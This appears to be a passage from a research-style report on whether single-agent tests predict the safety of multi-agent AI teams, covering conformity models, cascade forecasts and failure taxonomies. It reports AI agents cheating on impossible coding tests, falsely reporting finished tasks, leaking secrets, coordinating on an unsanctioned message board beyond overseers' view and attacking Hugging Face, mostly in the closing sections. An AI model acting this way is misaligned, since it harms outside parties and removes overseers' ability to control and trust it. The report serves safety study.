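Only the correlation of 0.72 is clearly different from zero. It is based on 19 models, and its 95% interval is 0.17 to 0.97 after allowing for similarities between models from the same developer. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the result mainly shows that two similar tests give similar results. The other correlations are too imprecise to rule out a relationship, because with about 20 models the study could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6.

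The researchers later expanded the study to 41 models, but only for the knowledge exams, the blackmail scenarios and the jailbreak test. Among the first 21 models, the more knowledgeable ones had been somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a rank correlation of −0.44. Among 40 models, the correlation was only −0.16. A small sample had also suggested a trade-off between a model's AgentHarm score and the share of harmless records it recognised on R-Judge. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18. When the researchers drew seven of those 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Other findings from only six or eight models, including those on harmful delegation and information sharing, may be unreliable for the same reason.

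Some scores are also misleading in themselves. R-Judge's headline measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that labels every record unsafe scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. An insurer that used this score to pick a checking agent could choose one that flags nearly every claim.

AgentHarm has a different weakness, because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A weak model can therefore score well without refusing anything. In a team, a more capable planner might give that model the steps it couldn't work out alone, and the model could then complete the harmful task. A weaker model can also make a team less harmful, as a weaker operator seems to have done in the computer tasks of Ding and colleagues.

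Even a strong link between two solo tests says little about team harm, because correlations don't pass reliably from one measure to the next. Suppose AgentHarm correlates at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, and resistance to jailbreaks correlates at 0.5 with a team's safety. The correlation between AgentHarm and team safety must then lie within

0.72 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.72²)(1 − 0.5²)),

which runs from −0.24 to 0.96. The insurer would have to measure that correlation on actual teams to find out where in the range it falls.

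## Predicting groups from how one agent responds to others

Solo scores describe how an agent behaves alone. A researcher can also measure an agent's response function by telling it what other agents have done and recording how often it then takes a given action. For the insurer, one value of this function might be the chance that the paying agent releases the money after the checking agent approves a suspicious claim.

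The forecast combines the response function with the team's arrangement, so the limit on what solo scores can predict doesn't apply. If two teams run the same agents with different links, their agents see different things, and the forecast can differ between the teams. This makes response functions the best case for predicting groups from tests of single agents, and such forecasts have worked well in simple settings.

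### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed agents a list of the other agents in their group and the opinion each one held. There were two options, A and B, with no reason to prefer either, and the agent had to pick one. Let m be the group's average opinion, from −1 if everyone supports B to 1 if everyone supports A. For nine of ten models, the probability of picking A was close to

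P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support A, so m = 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent picks A with 69% probability. That exceeds the current 60% support, so the majority tends to grow until nearly all agents agree. If β is 0.5, the probability is 55% and the majority tends to shrink; the dividing line is β = 1. This mean-field calculation treats each agent as responding to an average and ignores which agents hold which opinion. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, whose atoms tend to align with one another.

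In groups of 50, agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while agents running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, the majority force weakened as groups grew, and agreement became unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this limit to perception, since agents in large groups still follow a clear majority but have trouble recognising a narrow one.

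Similar methods can predict shared conventions. In 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported that populations of language models develop conventions without central direction, and that tests of isolated agents don't easily reveal the population's biases. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) modelled such populations using the probability that an agent's memory changes in a given way after it meets another agent. For most combinations of model and word pair, the calculation showed that either only the favoured word could last as a convention or both words could. When both can last, the agents' preferences aren't enough to predict which one the population will adopt.

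*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to safety. It adds a bias h to the curve, replacing βm with β(m + h), and fits the curve for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. An agent picks its preferred opinion 69% of the time when the group is evenly divided, but only 6% of the time when 95% of the group holds the other opinion. A group that starts with a large majority against its agents' preference can therefore stay that way, with about 94% holding the opinion they don't prefer.

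For each β, the theory gives the largest bias that a majority can override, about 0.27 when β is 2. To test this, the researchers ran groups in which 95% of agents started with the opinion they were biased against, using 20 opinion pairs per model. The calculated boundary correctly separated the pairs where the groups kept the initial majority opinion from those where they returned to their preferred one. More than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B and about 30% for ChatGPT fell on the side where a group can get stuck.

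The paper calls these groups misaligned, by which it means only that a group holds an opinion against its own bias. The pairs include pizza and pasta, and the agents only state opinions. The result shows that single-agent measurements can predict when a group will override its members' preferences, but it doesn't show how often a group would override a refusal to do harm.

### Predicting whether a post spreads

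In these experiments every agent could see, or might meet, every other agent. Most teams restrict who sees what, as the insurer's chain does. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, put 1,000 agents on networks where each agent saw only its own contacts. They then tried to predict how far a social media post would spread.

The agents ran Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. The prompt described the agent as a user trying to maximise engagement. It included a post and the information that m of the k accounts the agent followed supported the post. The agent answered yes or no to sharing it. Two of the posts called for limiting or stopping migration, one for defunding the police and one for a right to own guns.

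Baumann and Starnini measured the response function f(m, k) by asking each question 200 times and calculating the share of yes answers. They covered every number of contacts that occurred in their networks, up to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

In a cascade, a random fraction of agents, the seeds, share the post at the start. Another agent decides each time more of its contacts have shared, and once it shares it can't take that back. The chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is therefore

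F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

Suppose an agent with three contacts has a 20% chance of sharing when one contact has shared, 50% when two have and 75% when all three have. The chance that it has shared is then 20% after one contact shares, 60% after two (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) and 90% after three.

Baumann and Starnini used f to simulate cascades, replacing each query to the model with a random draw with probability f. They also used f in a mean-field theory, which needs no simulation. The calculation starts with a guess for q, the chance that any given contact has shared. It then finds how likely that contact would be to share given its own contacts, and uses the result as the next guess. With the probabilities above, three contacts per agent and 10% of agents as seeds, q goes from 10% to 13.8% to 15.3% and eventually settles at 16.4%. About 20% of all agents end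 up sharing the post.

Finally, they ran the full population on three kinds of network, querying the model at every decision. The first was a sparse random network with an average of two contacts per agent, and the second was a denser random network with an average of five. In the third, most agents had three to five contacts, but a few hubs had more than a hundred.

### Why the fraction of contacts isn't enough

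The measurements show that an agent's probability of sharing a post depends on how many contacts it has, as well as on the fraction of them that have shared it. Many older models of human behaviour use a simpler response function that depends only on the fraction. When an agent sees 2 of its 10 contacts share a post, it shares the post with a probability of at most 1%. When it sees 20 of 100 do so, which is the same fraction, the probability is between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts becomes more likely than not to share once about 30% of them have, while an agent with 152 contacts needs only about 10%.

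The probability of sharing also depends on the post, mostly for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts has shared a post, the probability that the agent shares it too is 82% for the gun post and at most 23% for each of the other posts.

To find out how much worse their predictions would be if they ignored the number of contacts, Baumann and Starnini averaged the response curves over all the numbers of contacts that occurred in a network. They gave this average curve to every agent and recalculated the tipping point, the smallest percentage of seeds that leads at least half the agents to share.

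| Post | Dense random network, full response (%) | Same network, averaged response (%) | Network with hubs, full response (%) | Same network, averaged response (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 10.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 1.0 or less |
| Stop migration | 21.1 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 1.0 or less |
| Defund the police | 13.5 | 11.3 | 9.9 | 1.0 or less |
| Right to own a gun | 5.8 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1.0 or less |

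Using the averaged response makes every predicted tipping point too low, and the error is largest on the network with hubs. Only 11% of agents in that network have ten or more contacts, but they account for 94% of the weight in the average, because the average weights each number of contacts equally, regardless of how many agents have it. The forecast therefore treats ordinary agents almost like hubs, which share more readily.

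Better weights reduced the average error but didn't remove it. Measuring the response in one large group and applying it to every agent also failed. When Baumann and Starnini applied that response by fraction, a seed of 0.5% set off a large cascade on every network. When they applied it by count, the post hardly spread beyond the seeds.

On the sparse network, averaging had the opposite effect for the gun post. The post reached half of the real agents from a seed of about 3%. The full response also predicted a large cascade, though from a smaller seed of about 1.6%, while the averaged response did not predict one. Since the direction of the error depends on the post, no fixed correction can remove it.

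Baumann and Starnini also derived a formula for the error. To a first approximation,

error in final size = Σ W(m, k) × δF(m, k),

where δF is the gap between the full and averaged versions of F, and the weight W is large for situations that agents often meet during the cascade. W also includes an amplification factor 1 / (1 − g), where g is the number of further links to sharing agents that one extra such link produces. At g = 0.5 the factor is 2, and at g = 0.95 it is 20. Small errors in measuring an agent therefore matter most near a tipping point, which is where an operator most needs an accurate forecast.

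The formula also explains why knowing how strongly the response depends on the number of contacts isn't enough to correct the forecast. On the dense random network, three posts had almost the same overall dependence, but their average errors ranged from 3.7 to 11.3 percentage points of the population. The error depends on whether the response deviates in situations that the cascade reaches. The approximation fails when only one of the two forecasts predicts a large cascade, as on the network with hubs.

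### How close the forecasts came

Forecasts that used the full response function were close to the observed tipping points. On the dense random network, predicted tipping points ranged from 5.8% to 21.1% across the four posts, and those observed in the population of real agents ranged from 5.9% to 20.6%. On the network with hubs, the predicted range was 4.4% to 13.3% and the observed range was 5.6% to 14.7%. Baumann and Starnini attribute such gaps near the tipping point to the limited size of the networks.

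A more puzzling misfit is that the police post and, to a lesser extent, the post about limiting migration spread slightly earlier than predicted. On both random networks, the police post's real cascades were closer to the averaged forecast than to the full one. The model received the same prompts in the test and in the population, so its responses in the two should differ only by sampling error. The paper gives no other explanation.

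The identical prompts also make the overall success less surprising, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. Each decision depends only on the post, m and k, and the experiment measured the response to every combination that could occur. It mainly shows how badly a forecast can fail when the measurement leaves out something the agent responds to.

### Better single steps, worse group forecasts

*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) studied what happens when the measurement leaves things out. Itkin reanalysed 9,455 published runs in which 32 agents with different personas exchanged messages and repeatedly agreed or disagreed with a statement. He replaced the agents with small regression formulas and compared a formula that used the group's average opinion with one that also used the opinions of each agent's neighbours.

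Information about neighbours improved predictions of an agent's next opinion in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test setting. On unfamiliar questions, it also reduced the error in the forecast of the group's average opinion by 0.032 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.047) on a scale from −1 to 1. When both the questions and the network were unfamiliar, the estimated gain was 0.024, but the interval included zero (−0.006 to 0.056). The gain was clear again, at 0.031, when Itkin added features describing the questions and personas, so the uncertain result does not show that neighbours' opinions are useless.

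Single-step predictions sometimes improved while group predictions got worse. For Llama on subjective questions with an unfamiliar network, adding information about neighbours improved single-step predictions but increased the group error from 0.42 to 0.53. A formula that ignored all other agents was the worst of the three at predicting single steps, yet its group error was only 0.17. Itkin chose this example because it showed the reversal so clearly, so it isn't typical.

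Single-step tests are easier than simulations because the formula is given the real state of the group each time. In a simulation, it uses its own earlier predictions instead. If it slightly overestimates agreement in one round, the simulated agents respond to too much agreement in the next, and the error can grow.

Even very accurate single-step predictions guarantee little about the group. Itkin gives a standard bound: the error in a group average is at most the average's range times √(D/2), where D is the sum of the prediction errors over all agents and rounds. With 32 agents and 8 rounds, D covers 256 decisions. If each contributes only 0.01 and the range is 2, the bound is 2 × √(2.56/2) ≈ 2.3, which is larger than the greatest possible error of 2.

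Itkin also tested the formulas on 24 new statements, with the comparisons fixed in advance. For agents running Qwen, a simple model fitted to the first three rounds had about a tenth of the squared error of a network formula adjusted using the same rounds. The simple model used only how often agents kept or changed their opinions. An operator should therefore check that an elaborate forecast beats a simple one before relying on it.

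### What changes in a working team

Baumann and Starnini tested one small model, one prompt and four posts, using agents without memory that made one yes-or-no decision at a time. Some of these limits only make it unclear how far the result extends. The insurer could measure a larger model on its own kinds of claims, although the differences between posts suggest it would have to measure each kind separately. The insurer has only four agents, which is an advantage because it can simulate them directly instead of relying on averages that suit large groups.

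A working team can't meet the requirement that the prompt be identical each time. The checking agent might write "approved", "approved, but the date looks odd" or a page of reasoning, and the paying agent may react differently to each. A test can cover only a sample of these messages. The insurer could restrict the agents to a few fixed messages, which would make the forecast more reliable but also remove details that might prevent a mistake.

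An agent's response also depends on who the other agents are and how the prompt presents them. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that reversing the order of the listed agents could raise accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), an agent's tendency to adopt a wrong majority answer depended on the identities of the agents giving it. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) grouped 12 agents running a larger model with 12 running a smaller one from the same family, and the smaller model's agents moved most of the way to the larger model's choice. A curve based only on the number of agents in favour would miss these effects.

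The curve's shape can also differ between models. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama3-70B's conformity in one test fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the number of other agents giving the same answer dropped from six to three. In another test, Qwen2-72B's conformity rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when that number dropped from six to five. The insurer would therefore have to repeat the measurements whenever it changed a model.

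Memory is a problem too, because an agent that has already declined twice may answer differently from one asked for the first time. The formula for F would then no longer hold, because it multiplies the probabilities as if they were independent. A tester can measure how the response depends on memory, as the work on conventions does, but an agent in the insurer's team remembers documents and conversations, which can differ in far more ways than a short list of earlier word choices.

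Agents that use tools and divide work also choose among many actions, and each action changes what the next agent sees. If the reading agent leaves a page out of its summary, this can change the case the checking agent sees as well as how many other agents approve. Response functions are therefore most promising for predicting a few well-defined decisions, such as whether to stop a payment, and much less promising for forecasting everything a team does.

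### Measuring whether agents report a hazard

One such decision is whether an agent reports a hazard that its colleagues have ignored. A tester could give the agent a suspicious claim, vary how many colleagues have already handled it without comment, and measure how often the agent reports it.

Suppose each of the insurer's four agents would report the problem 80% of the time if it saw the claim first. If they acted independently, all four would fail to report it in 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of cases. Now suppose the chance of a report falls to 50% after one agent has failed to report the problem, 30% after two and 20% after three. All four would then fail to report it in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 5.6% of cases, 35 times as many, even though each agent's solo score is still 80%.

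Testing all four roles with zero to three silent colleagues, 200 times each, would take 3,200 queries per hazard. That is affordable, and the insurer could reuse the results for several arrangements. It would still have to run some teams to check the forecast, and the result would cover only harm that a report could prevent.

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) measured how often agents cheated when a teammate behaved well or badly. They gave 420 teams coding tasks that no honest program could pass, because one of the five tests contradicted the instructions. Each team had three agents running the same model and a fourth that followed a script. When the fourth agent was silent, the others cheated 62.9% of the time. The rate was 66.2% when the fourth agent said it had cheated, and 55.7% when it said it had left the test failing and explained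 why.

These averages over seven models understate the effect on some of them, because a colleague's message affected only models that weren't already consistently cheating or consistently honest. The reported odds ratios are 1.96 for the cheating message and 0.35 for the honest one. For a model that cheats 40% of the time when its colleague is silent, they would imply cheating rates of about 57% and 19%. The experiment used only one scripted colleague, so it doesn't show how the response changes with the number of agents that cheat.

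*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) found that a colleague's view changed an agent's audit judgement in 11 of 12 settings. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether agents tested for, discovered and fixed harm, but did so inside working teams. *Avalon-M1* (2026) shows why a tester should measure reporting separately from refusal. At least 99% of its agents refused to sign a doctored safety report at every stage of training, and agents also refused to join an attack when others pressed them to. But they became less likely to report problems to humans during training, and in some scenarios reporting didn't recover.

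None of these studies both measures how an agent's chance of reporting a hazard changes with the number of colleagues who have ignored it and uses the result to forecast a team's harm rate. A convincing test would measure these responses first, publish the forecast, and then compare it with harm in teams whose arrangements and hazards were not used in the measurements.

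## What records of running systems show

Testers can measure an agent's responses only in situations they think of, but records of running teams also include situations nobody planned, with real tools, long runs and people who don't follow a script. For example, the insurer's practice cases never included duplicate invoices, but it might learn from its records that some claimants send the same invoice twice and that its agents then pay twice.

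Records of running systems usually lack a score for the same agents working alone under the same conditions, so they can't be used to calculate the gap between single agents and teams. They also rarely include the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Five wrong payments are a harm rate of 5% if the team handled 100 claims, but 0.005% if it handled 100,000. Even the count of failures is often too low. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for teams, about 75% of failures raised no error and were found only by inspecting the output.

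### Fourteen kinds of failure

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which several later papers use to label failures in teams of agents. It has 14 failure modes in three categories. System design issues include agents ignoring their instructions or failing to recognize when to stop. Inter-agent misalignment covers coordination failures, such as ignoring what another agent wrote. Task verification covers missing or mistaken checks of the result.

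An early version of the dataset used five software frameworks and 150 tasks, and human experts identified the failure modes, according to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The dataset later grew to more than 1,600 traces, or logs of team runs, from seven frameworks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* describes a release of 1,242 traces. OpenAI's o1 model labeled every failure mode as present or absent in each of these traces.

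The model's labels agreed with those of human experts at a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the model and the experts each marked 10% of traces as showing a certain failure mode, they would agree on 82% of traces by chance (0.1² + 0.9²), so a kappa of 0.77 means they agree on about 96%. But the experts would not mark about a fifth of the traces that the model marks.

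Coordination may be especially hard to label. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether agents had properly established shared facts, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.398. LLM judges in *MAESTRO* also disagreed about the detailed causes of failures, even with the same inputs and definitions.

### How many failures involve coordination

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a rate for each MAST mode, with 32.3% under inter-agent misalignment. The paper describes these as rates from its own agents' runs, so the share in Cemri and colleagues' data may differ. The last column below is a judgement based on the definitions.

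| Failure mode under inter-agent misalignment | Rate (%) | Possible with one agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting against its own stated reasoning | 13.2 | Yes |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4 | Yes |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8 | Yes |
| Restarting the conversation | 2.2 | Yes |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 | No |
| Withholding information from another agent | 0.8 | No |

Failures that strictly require a second agent account for only 2.7 of the 32.3 percentage points. A tester could look for the rest in a single agent, although teamwork may make them more common. Some failures in the other categories also depend on the team, such as when a checking agent approves another agent's mistake. The 32.3% is therefore a rough estimate of how much single-agent tests might miss, and it could be too high or too low.

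The 32.3% figure also doesn't measure how much of the variance in failure rates between teams coordination explains. If every team failed equally often and 32.3% of each team's failures involved coordination, there would be no variance between teams to explain. Almost all of these failures are task failures, because the 14 modes describe how the work went wrong, not whether anyone was harmed.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better base models won't be enough to prevent all the failures in MAST. If they are right, better agents could improve a team only so far. Records of failures alone can't establish this. That would require running the same teams again with better models, and the Stanford release covers only teams running GPT-4o or Claude. According to the 2025 survey, clearer roles and better coordination also weren't enough to fix the failures.

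A design might still indicate which failures to expect. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matched three forecasting failures to modes in MAST and suggests this is feasible, though one failure didn't fit any single mode well.

Finding rare kinds of failure takes far more records. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. Samples of 50 runs contained about 81% of the labels on average, but finding 99% took 2,000 runs. Excessive agreement with others was among the rarest labels, and it could lead the insurer's checking agent to approve a bad claim.

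### Six agents with real tools

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents email accounts, persistent memory and control of their own virtual computers, rather than set tasks like those given to MAST's teams. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, often trying to make them misbehave.

The paper documents eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. One agent disabled its own email client to protect a secret but didn't reliably check that the secret was gone.

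A tester could look for many of these failures with one agent and one person. Others involved several agents, which spread unsafe practices and passed on libellous claims. Contact between agents may also have helped prevent trouble, since agents coordinated over a suspicious request in one of the five unsuccessful attempts to cause it.

The eleven cases from Shapira and colleagues don't give a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for vulnerabilities and one example is enough to show that a vulnerability exists. Their setup also can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the group, because four agents running Kimi K2.5 shared one chat server and two running Claude Opus 4.6 shared another. People started most of the agents' actions, and the scheduling features that should have let agents act unprompted often failed, so the agents probably influenced one another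 less than two weeks of continuous running would suggest.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from one another.

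The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

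The agents had formed a team that nobody designed. The plan contained no links between them, so a forecast based on it would have treated them as thousands of separate individuals. Even a perfect response function would have been of little use to a forecaster who didn't know that the agents could see one another's messages.

The harm rate depends on what counts as a run. If each agent counts as a run and OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 3.5% of them joined the attack. But if the agents on the board count as one team, there was a single harmful run, and one run is not enough to estimate a rate.

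### What OpenAI could have measured beforehand

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. OpenAI created the test after the incident, so neither model had a score on it beforehand.

The training records are the closest thing to an earlier measurement. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' reasoning from one of the internal model's training runs and found that they had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. Agents had also been leaving one another messages in shared software since May, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

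The new test also shows that such a score can depend heavily on the agent's instructions and software. In preliminary experiments, the propensity to compromise infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its original level when OpenAI used the system prompt and software of its coding product. Testing the models only in that setup could have underestimated the research agents' rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that the product's automatic reviewer, a kind of run-time monitor, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

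### Disposition and interaction

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to both the individual agents and their interactions. It cites impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long runs, and messages that led other agents away from their goal.

Much of this was visible in how individual agents responded to their tasks. The benchmark had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. A tester could give one agent an impossible task and a large reasoning budget to see whether it starts looking for a way to cheat.

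In METR's investigation, agents in contact with one another shared discoveries and assigned each other work, and some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful for the others. METR concluded that the group reached some milestones that agents working alone probably couldn't have reached, even in long runs. It was less sure how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

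The group's behavior also changed within hours. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face and another shared it. The information and opportunities available to the agents changed during that time, but their training stayed the same.

METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The reasons included getting information about the benchmark's scoring program or access to it (97 agents), following an assignment or division of labour (25), and helping the group (21). An agent could have several reasons. METR didn't check these classifications in detail, and an agent's stated reasons may not include everything that influenced it.

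Agents occasionally restrained one another. One agent asked whether to email a dataset's owner and dropped the idea when another objected. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them went on to do it. A test of whether agents report hazards would therefore have been useful here, even if it tested each agent alone.

### Two readings of the incident

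In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) argues that safety often fails to compose, meaning that a group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or gain a dangerous ability that none of them has. He thinks the group made the agents' individual failures worse in the Hugging Face incident, because some agents justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were taking part. He also cites the controlled comparison in which Shen and colleagues found teams less ethical than lone agents.

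Alternatively, the agents may already have been unsafe, and the group only brought them together. Anderson acknowledges that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. This selection could explain even the very high participation rate. Suppose 6% of 20,000 agents would attack an outside company given the chance, and only those agents looked for the board. All 1,200 agents on it would then join the attack, even if none of them influenced another.

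Agents running the same model may also change their behaviour together because they face the same situation. Anderson warns that something in a shared environment could make many of them misbehave at once. In the records, this could look as if the behaviour had spread from agent to agent.

Many of the agents were already trying to cheat when they found one another, so the incident doesn't show that safe agents can form an unsafe team. But the number of cheating agents alone can't explain why some agents sacrificed their own tasks for the group, or how agents used discoveries they hadn't made themselves. The evidence fits a combination of unsafe individuals and a group that made them more dangerous, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

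### Data that would separate the readings

To measure the two contributions, researchers would have to assign agents to conditions at random, because the agents on the board had selected themselves. Each agent could work alone in a sealed copy of the environment, on the same impossible task and with the same budget. The researchers would vary what it saw of other agents' work and record any attempt to attack an outside system, successful or not. The percentages below are hypothetical.

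| What the agent sees | Agents are already willing (%) | Findings prompt attempts (%) | Peers' example prompts attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Other agents' findings | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| News that other agents have joined an attack | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Real results would probably mix these patterns. Repeating the experiment with solvable tasks would show whether messages can also lead agents to cheat when they have no reason to. After a wrong payment, the insurer could run a similar test by rerunning the paying agent with and without the checking agent's message.

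METR has asked for the access such work would need. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar incidents. It also suggests removing parts of the training data to test whether training agents to collaborate made them more willing to join the group. METR couldn't run the internal model during its investigation, and OpenAI says it has deactivated that model and restricted researchers' access to it. For now, outsiders could try the experiment only on GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents involved.
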